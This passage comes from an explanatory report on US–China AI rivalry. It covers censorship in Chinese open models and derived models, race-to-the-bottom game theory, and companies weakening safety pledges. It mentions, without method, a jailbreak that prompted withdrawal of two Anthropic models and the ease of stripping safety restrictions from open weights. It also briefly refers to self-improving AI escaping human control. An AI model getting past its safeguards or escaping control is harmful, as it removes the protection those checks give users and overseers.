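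These results do not show deliberate sabotage, and Hirundo says it cannot tell whether anyone intended the difference. It tested one small model on one task, which it chose because the gap was clearest there. Hirundo also sells repairs for such models.

### Do derived models lose the censorship?

At least some Chinese models do. In July 2026 the American company CTGT built a new model from the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. Each pair had one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the new model had not inherited the censorship. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that evidence showed the state had held them in "internment-type facilities".

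CTGT tested only one pair of models and could not explain why the censorship had disappeared. It also sells customised models to banks, and their fear of inherited censorship hurts its business, although it says its products do not use Chinese models.

Other companies have reported large reductions. Interpretic's modified Qwen censored 3.5% of its answers to the sensitive questions, down from 86.7%. On Hirundo's own test, the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. Both companies were testing their own products.

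Independent testers are more cautious. Ozerov found that some models derived from Qwen were less favourable to China, but the original slant sometimes returned. The China Media Project tested models from ten companies, including Chinese originals and models built on them, and found none completely free of Chinese official influence. Its report, *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, received funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, a government body set up to counter foreign influence.

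Developers can apparently remove most of the censorship if they want to. But someone who adapts Qwen to answer questions about hotel bookings has no reason to check its answers about Tiananmen Square, and most of the 151,448 derived models were probably built for similar purposes. Whether a derived model keeps the censorship therefore depends on whether its developer looked for it.

### Trojan horse or raw material?

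Critics of Chinese models worry about both propaganda and dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee compares the models to Huawei equipment. Small American telephone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove it. The committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse* (Raleigh, 2026) also warns of global dependency, censorship and political leverage.

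The opposite view is that open-weight models protect political independence better than closed ones. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, told Albergotti that Chinese models were "raw materials". A user who dislikes a model's politics can change them, and the Chinese company cannot alter a downloaded copy. Anyone can therefore test a copy of Qwen repeatedly, knowing it is still the same model. The owner of a closed chatbot can change its politics at any time, as xAI did with Grok.

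However, companies usually publish a model's parameters without the text they trained it on, which limits what researchers can inspect. Researchers can ask the model thousands of questions but cannot see its political slant directly, so they may miss a bias they don't test for. Few users have the skill or money to correct a model, and people who use a finished product may not even know which model it uses.

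The evidence on propaganda supports a narrower worry than that of a Trojan horse. The censorship persists when the models are downloaded, but it is uneven, often weaker in languages other than Chinese, and correctable. No test has measured whether Chinese models have changed foreigners' opinions. The answers CEIAS got about Australia were so clumsy that they might have persuaded nobody. An answer that left out an important fact without saying so could do more harm.

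The argument that foreign companies could become dependent on Chinese models is stronger, though it has little to do with propaganda. A company can keep using its old copy, but it will want newer models, and the House committee reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the best ones. Some new Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate terms. But in August, 81% of 178 large Chinese models examined by Hugging Face still had one of two standard licences that permit commercial use. Replacing a model can take months, according to the committee, but it is still easier than replacing a telephone network.

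The same freedom that lets users remove censorship also lets them remove safety restrictions. A rule that prevented one would probably prevent the other.

### Rival offers to the rest of the world

The United States wants other countries to buy American AI instead. Trump signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program on the same day as his order against "woke AI". The program invites groups of companies to offer foreign customers complete packages of chips, data centre services, models, security and applications, with help from federal lenders. One stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

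China has less to offer in chips, but it can give away capable models. In September 2024 its government announced a plan to help developing countries build AI skills, and promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. Alibaba sells Qwen through its cloud business to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa. According to the House committee, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

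It is uncertain how far China's release of open models is a plan for political influence. *Two Loops* (USCC, March 2026), a report from a US congressional commission, leaves open whether China chose openness or adapted to the chip shortage caused by American export controls. But Colville and colleagues found some Chinese officials and scholars writing about using AI to "command greater discourse power on the international stage". A company may publish a model to attract customers while officials hope it will also increase China's influence over international debate.

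American packages create dependence too. A customer who uses a closed model through an American company's service can lose access overnight, as foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 did in the summer of 2026. Chinese open-weight models have an advantage because no government can switch off a downloaded copy.

Some countries would rather depend on neither power. In October 2026 Aleph Alpha presented Kolibri, a German model for public administration and industry. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) described it as "sovereign AI made in Germany". The word "sovereign" can mislead, because Kolibri belongs to a private company that has agreed to form a transatlantic business with Cohere of Canada. Governments also have practical reasons to support local models. Latvia's TildeOpen, for example, was partly meant to provide better service in small languages.

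A model built outside China may still give answers that reflect Chinese influence. In Ozerov's ranking, South Korea's Solar Pro 4 was more favourable to China than several Chinese models, including MiniMax M3. The ranking does not show why, but developers everywhere draw on much of the same web text, including the state media that Waight and colleagues found in it.

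## Why might a race lead developers to take less care over safety?

Careful work takes time, and a developer who does it may lose to a rival who doesn't. Developers in a race can therefore take risks that none of them would take without rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents this idea as a short mathematical model that many later researchers have built on.

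### The model

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is equally bad for every team, however careful the losers were.

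A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much worse it considers a rival's safe win than its own. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

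### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only with a safety level below s − D, because it has to make up for its lower capability. Overtaking therefore gives the follower a payoff of just under s − D. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value of a rival's safe win. The follower gains by cutting corners if

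s − D > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > D/e. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its safety no higher than D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without spelling out these steps. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also derive it as a special case of a more general model.

With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

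| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

In the middle row, a completely safe leader would lose. The follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.8, which is better for it than the 0.6 it would get from the leader's victory. Once the leader cuts its safety to 0.5, the follower would get about 0.3 either way, so it has no reason to overtake.

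In the model, a lead of the same size becomes more dangerous as enmity rises. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a real lead or real enmity on the model's scales.

### Why fear of propaganda matters

Enmity depends on what people believe about their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it can be high because two states are already rivals or because losing would do one of them great harm. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would bring worldwide propaganda expects great harm from losing, and this belief raises e. If it raised e from 0.4 to 0.8 in the example above, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 75%, even if the rival would never have spread propaganda.

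The development of the atomic bomb is a case of mistaken fear of a rival leading to real risks. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some remained uneasy until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to continue partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

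Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity, but in their derivation the follower's enmity, rather than the leader's own, limits the leader's safety. While American companies are ahead, Chinese fear of American domination may therefore put more pressure on them to take less care than American fear of Chinese propaganda does. American fear matters directly when the leader is unsure of its lead, because it then has to consider what losing would mean. It also matters indirectly if American talk of winning makes China more afraid.

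### More teams and more information

The risk also depends on the number of teams and what they know about one another. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
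| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than the speed gained by cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

The risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the circumstances. If enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster with two teams is 33% when each knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both. Knowing everyone's capability is dangerous when it reveals that the leading teams are close.

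In this model the team with the higher score always wins, but real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore make the chance of winning

1 / (1 + exp(−m × gap))

where the gap is the difference between the two scores and m is how decisive a small advantage is. With a gap of 0.1, the team ahead wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 99% of the time if m is 50. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because cutting corners is then more likely to pay off. Public information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive.

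One example is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented the build-up. By the same reasoning, public tests that show a large American lead in AI could calm the race, while tests that show a near-tie could intensify it.

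### Can safety research make things worse?

In the original model, a small improvement in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. If it reduced speed by only a fraction k of that amount, the leader could maintain a safety level of D/(ke). Halving the loss of speed would raise safety from 0.25 to 0.5 in the high-enmity example, which is a good argument for safety research.

Developers may take bigger risks when technology becomes safer, as some drivers do when they wear seat belts. Suppose that a developer can build a modest system with a 5% risk of disaster or a powerful one with a 30% risk, and chooses the modest one. A safety breakthrough then cuts the risks to 2% and 12%. The developer might now build the powerful system to beat its rival, and the risk would rise from 5% to 12%.

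Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show that more safety research can increase the risk in a race between two states. Beyond a certain point, though, more research always reduces the risk, and that point comes sooner when enmity is high. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model, explains that developers have little room to take further risks if they are already building the most powerful systems they can.

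The group also considers an overall increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions. A more realistic worry is that competition will cancel out some or all of the benefit of a breakthrough. Safety research is therefore still worth doing, but it may achieve less in a race.

### When would a state choose to pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that pausing can be in a state's own interest, although opponents of a pause often argue that any country that stopped would hand victory to its rival. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The model uses a 15% risk of disaster from a race, based on surveys of AI researchers.

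The most important quantity is C, the cost of losing control of AI compared with the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. Suppose that the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence. Their formulas then give these results:

| Cost of losing control (C) | What is in each state's interest |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
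| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause if the rival pauses, race if it races |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

Someone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction would probably put C far above 8.9, while someone who expects an expensive but manageable accident might put it below 1.6. Much of the disagreement about a pause may therefore be about how bad a disaster would be.

A state that expects a rival's victory to bring worldwide propaganda will see a larger advantage in winning, so it will have to fear losing control more before it agrees to pause. If the winner's advantage instead falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

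A capability gap can make the two states' interests differ. With a lead of 0.2 and C = 2, the leader should pause even if its rival races, while the follower should race even if the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

The model favours pausing in one respect, because it assumes that a state that pauses takes no risk but can still win. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until people can develop it safely. The paper's argument that governments increasingly fear losing control relies partly on summits, declarations and new safety institutes, but a state gives up much less by taking these steps than it would by pausing.

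### Slowing down together

Developers can also slow down without pausing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race without a finish line, in which two companies can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate g, on a scale where a company's top development speed is 1. While the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

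In the simplest version, that risk is a constant rate λ. If both companies start level with safety knowledge, they can keep pace with it as long as

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where α is how much a company's own progress increases its profits and β is how much its rival's progress reduces them. Racing can also be stable, but only if λ is no higher than (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the companies will race when the risk is below 0.5, and racing at all times is no longer stable above 1. Between those values, what each company does depends on what it expects the other to do.

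In this model, cooperation becomes easier when safety research is faster and, more surprisingly, when a rival's progress does more harm. If that harm (β) rises from 1 to 1.5, the companies can cooperate at a risk of 0.25 instead of 0.5, because they gain less from racing side by side. Enmity is therefore not always harmful if each side can see what the other is doing and respond.

Secrecy undermines such cooperation. A company that can develop a model privately for months may build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies can cooperate only if rivals notice soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track models that companies have not yet released. More information can increase the danger in the original model because each team chooses its safety level only once, but it helps here because each company can respond to the other's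 restraint by holding back too.

Developers also need to trust each other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors joined it. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said it would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a race in which each company suspects that its rival might never stop. If trust is too low, both keep going until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, better monitoring can make matters worse at first, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

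### How realistic are the assumptions?

Real races may have no single winner, because several developers could build very powerful AI within months of each other. Any of them could then cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's choices also affect the risk, because each side benefits less from its own caution. But if losing isn't permanent, people have less reason to fear it, which should reduce enmity.

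States don't act like single people either. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president's party may care more about winning the next election than about the country's long-term interest. Companies within a country also compete. An American developer may be months ahead of China but only slightly ahead of another American company, and that smaller lead may determine how much care it can take.

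*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. It also finds that if the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect to lose more than they gain from building AGI. Merging companies could reduce this pressure, though it would also concentrate power over what chatbots tell people.

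The assumption that everyone suffers equally from a disaster is plausible for human extinction but not for smaller accidents. If a disaster hurt only the winner, and the loser still got 1 − e, the leader could maintain a safety level of 1 − e + D. With a lead (D) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.8, its safety would be 0.4 instead of 0.25, because the follower would have less reason to fear a careless leader. Some governments may also care more about disasters than others. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies probably care more than autocracies, but a democracy would still take less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

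The assumption that safety work always slows development is the easiest to challenge. Some safety work makes a product better, since customers don't want an AI system that ignores instructions or leaks their data. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that lower safety standards could weaken the United States against China, because unreliable AI in military systems could cause mistakes and give enemies weaknesses to exploit. Competition may encourage this kind of safety work, but it is less likely to encourage precautions against rare disasters, which customers can't see and which may not bring any benefit before a rival releases its next model.

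### Does a large lead buy time for safety?

The formula D/e (lead divided by enmity) supports the case for a large lead. If enmity is 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.25, but a lead of 0.8 allows complete safety. This is the strongest argument for Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to get well ahead of China and then slow down.

A developer with a real lead may not keep it long enough to finish safety work. Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its extreme secrecy. Ord concludes that developers should not leave safety work until just before they build powerful AI, because ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

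A moderate lead can also be more dangerous than none. Stafford and colleagues find that a follower takes the greatest risks when enmity is high and it is close enough behind to win by cutting corners. A follower much further behind may give up, and one that has caught up no longer needs to take such risks. The American lead over China, about half a year in the 2026 measurements, could be in the dangerous range if China's leaders thought losing would be intolerable.

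Even a leader with time to spare may not use it for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race without a finish line, a leader will wait for safety research to catch up only if its AI is not too far ahead of that research. If the gap is larger, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing. A plan to race first and make AI safe later could therefore fail, because the developer's AI may be too far ahead of safety research by the time the developer is supposed to slow down.

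How a country gets its lead also affects safety. Export controls on chips may make the American lead larger, but they may also increase enmity, because Chinese state media present them as an attempt to hold China back. If controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.375, making the race more dangerous despite the larger lead.

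## What has competition done to safety commitments and regulation so far?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that a company that stopped alone might leave the lead to less careful rivals, which is the same reasoning found in race models. Few decisions have such a clear documented link to competition. US officials have cited the race with China as a reason to loosen rules on AI companies, but have also used export controls to decide what those companies may release.

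### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The plan set levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched each with precautions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level.

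Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), blaming a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would "set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic now plans to follow one list of precautions whatever its rivals do. A second, stricter list describes what the whole industry should do, but Anthropic will not promise to follow it alone.

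Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most from its own commitments on AI that could do the work of large teams of top researchers. It recommends that companies make a strong argument that not even a leading state could cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing such a model. Anthropic itself promises to do security research, monitor its own AI development closely and publish reports, but it does not guarantee safety.

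Anthropic still promises to delay its most powerful models in some cases. The promises cover models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

| Position of rivals | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| None is close to a comparable model | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All those close have strong safeguards | Yes, until its own are at least as good |
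| At least one is close and has weak safeguards | No |

The last row follows from what the policy leaves out, and it describes the most dangerous situation in race models. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it made explicit in an April update (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's statements at the time suggest that competition was a cause. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic was preparing for a situation that it acknowledged had not yet happened, in which one developer pauses and careless rivals overtake it.

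Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the new policy that have less to do with rivals. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger level, which weakened the public case for action. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest precautions might be impossible for any single company to take alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". A company without rivals would face that problem too, though it could more easily wait for a solution.

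The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. If she is right, competition led Anthropic to abandon a promise that had never done much to protect the public.

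Anthropic still appeared cautious in some ways afterwards. In April it announced Mythos Preview but kept it from general release because it judged the model too good at finding weaknesses in software. The new policy also requires a public report on risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and outsiders can't rely on a company's restraint if the company is free to end it.

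### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling severe risks. The revised version says "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

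The clause allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards in response to competition, but it does not show that OpenAI has done so. OpenAI must acknowledge any adjustment, so any use of the clause should be visible.

The conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't rule it out. If a rival cut its precautions by half, OpenAI could cut its own by 40% and still be the more careful company. It would also have to decide that the overall risk had barely changed, but it makes that judgment itself. If several companies adopted the same clause, one careless release could give all of them a reason to relax their precautions.

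In the same revision, OpenAI's tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy went from required to voluntary, according to Fortune (2025). This change matters more for propaganda, but it is weaker evidence of the race's effects, because a company might drop such a requirement after deciding that persuasion was not a catastrophic risk.

Clauses like OpenAI's let a company relax its voluntary rules if a rival behaves badly, but they do not exempt it from the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with rules such as the EU's AI Act, while the Preparedness Framework covers its own approach, including steps beyond what the law requires.

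### Military work

Google changed its AI principles in February 2025, dropping a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Its executives cited the global competition for leadership in AI as a reason and argued that democracies should lead.

Other companies made similar changes. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among companies that had banned military uses and gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. Defence contracts also bring in money, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious when companies say they seek them out of patriotism. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company can accept military work and still refuse some uses despite serious consequences.

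### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". They also accuse it of lobbying for self-serving regulation and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length, so "quietly" is a poor description.

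More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They included Nobel laureates, leading AI safety campaigners, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different aims may agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved without agreeing that the company should slow down.

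*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers' main evidence is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Former staff have made a similar complaint. According to PBS (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, said both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. However, one researcher's account cannot establish why executives made particular decisions.

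Anthropic's general defence is that it is running a different kind of race. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published ten days after the statement, quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had sought "a race to the top on safety". The idea is to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others have to compete on safety too.

Dario Amodei had defended Anthropic in more detail in October, in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that is reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei listed choices that had lost Anthropic money or political support, including imposing strict biological safeguards, delaying Mythos, backing a California safety law and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He also wrote that the race to the top works far better when the company pursuing it is at the frontier.

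Under that last claim, staying near the front is part of the safety strategy. The claim may be true, but it could justify almost any increase in speed, and critics cannot easily tell when the strategy has failed. One item on Calvin's list was a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better.

Some evidence supports the idea of a race to the top. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of its first one. California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such plans. But if other companies copied Anthropic's promises, they may also copy its retreat from them. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should commit to pausing if Anthropic could not.

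### How the race became a case against rules

In January 2025 President Trump ordered advisers to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (AI Safety Newsletter, 2025). The resulting AI Action Plan instructed agencies to find and remove rules that unnecessarily hindered AI, and to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding where to spend federal money on AI.

States have become the main source of American AI safety law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. An Illinois bill, SB 315, goes further by having auditors check whether companies follow their own plans, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

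Opponents of state AI laws say a patchwork of them would slow American companies while China moved ahead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 to one. AI Safety Newsletter reported in *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* that supporters of federal override tried again late that year.

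In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, he described the United States as racing adversaries for supremacy in AI. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them. The Senate vote also shows that politicians who fear losing to China do not always oppose regulation.

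The White House prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump published an accord on AI signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

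The chief executives of frontier companies had called for a slowdown earlier that month, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Companies that say they cannot slow down alone need a rule that binds their rivals, which a voluntary accord does not provide.

### How Anthropic lost two models for almost three weeks

The same administration has taken more control over the most capable models. In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out a licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

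The arrangement looked less voluntary after 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Mythos 5 was a version without Fable's strict safeguards.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The models returned on 1 July. Anthropic asked for a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is and for officials to hold every company to the same standards.

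OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It released the model to the public on 9 July, as AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reported.

The withdrawal is only partly evidence about rivalry with China. Governments use export controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, so the government's legal power to act came partly from that rivalry. But a jailbreak could help an American criminal as much as a Chinese spy, so the government might have acted for the same reason even without the rivalry.

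Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. A company that has watched the government pull a rival's best models off the market will probably treat a request for early access as an order. The Financial Times reported that CAISI and the National Security Agency would help set and monitor standards for approving models. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement, according to The Information.

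Secrecy has also spread to testing. In June, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #172* that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI still published its joint assessment of China's Kimi K3 in July. The public may therefore know less about American models than before, even if officials know more.

Rivalry can support both deregulation and state control because it makes speed valuable and makes AI look like a weapon. Wanting American companies to stay ahead is a reason to stop requiring them to publish safety plans or accept audits, while fear of what an enemy could do with a model is a reason to control its release. A government can do both at once, which makes the industry less accountable to the public and more accountable to the state. That could matter for propaganda, because officials who can delay a model without explaining why could also press a company about the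 model's political answers. There is no known case of officials using the power this way.

### Lobbying with China

In his 2025 essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law scholar Gilad Abiri calls the case for deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that politicians give up safety rules because they expect a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security in return. He thinks they will get none of these, because rivals soon copy new AI capabilities, good rules can help innovation, and unsafe AI gives adversaries better tools, including tools for information warfare. Since each country points to the other's lack of restraint, both can end up with weaker rules and the same relative position.

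His point about leads fits the record so far, since Chinese models are about half a year behind. His claim about innovation is harder to establish because some rules do slow companies down. The stronger version of his argument is that a few months' lead may not be worth the safeguards a country gives up to get it.

In August 2025, technology executives and investors committed more than $100 million to political spending in support of AI, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. Their fund, Leading the Future, opposes a patchwork of state AI laws and is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

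Build American AI, a group linked to the fund, made the argument on social media. Wired reported that it had paid influencers to warn their followers about Chinese AI. Viewers who didn't know who was paying could not take into account the sponsors' interest in lighter regulation.

How much this spending has achieved is uncertain. The November 2026 midterm elections favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, campaigns for regulation, so its judgment is not neutral either.

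Supporters of regulation lobby too. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a political fund that supports AI safety, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Anthropic also drafted a federal bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Calvin objected that the bill seemed to make it very hard for the government to block a company's AI systems. Mowshowitz doubted that it was better than no new law, because it would override so much state law. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft did not include everything the company wanted.

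Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture". In his view, Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it could easily meet. It is fair to ask whether any large company that requests regulation is seeking such an advantage, but Anthropic's proposals could be good for both the company and safety.

Competition with China can be used to argue both for and against restricting open-weight models. In July 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict them. Google and OpenAI signed, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Because Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, supporters of restrictions can present them as a defence against China, while opponents can argue that restrictions would leave the development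 of such models to China. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so each has a commercial reason to prefer one of these arguments.

### Countries and companies that don't fit

China has strict rules for chatbots, yet its models are close behind the best American ones. This makes it the best counterexample to the claim that a country must deregulate to compete. Competition has still influenced China's rules, as the softening of the 2023 measures showed.

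Heavy regulation does not guarantee that companies will be careful. China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral all received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. Mistral came last, although the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety. China's rules focus on chatbots' output, so a company could satisfy them without preparing for the disasters that the institute worries about.

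During the same race, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers. The institute campaigns for slower development, so it has little reason to flatter these companies.

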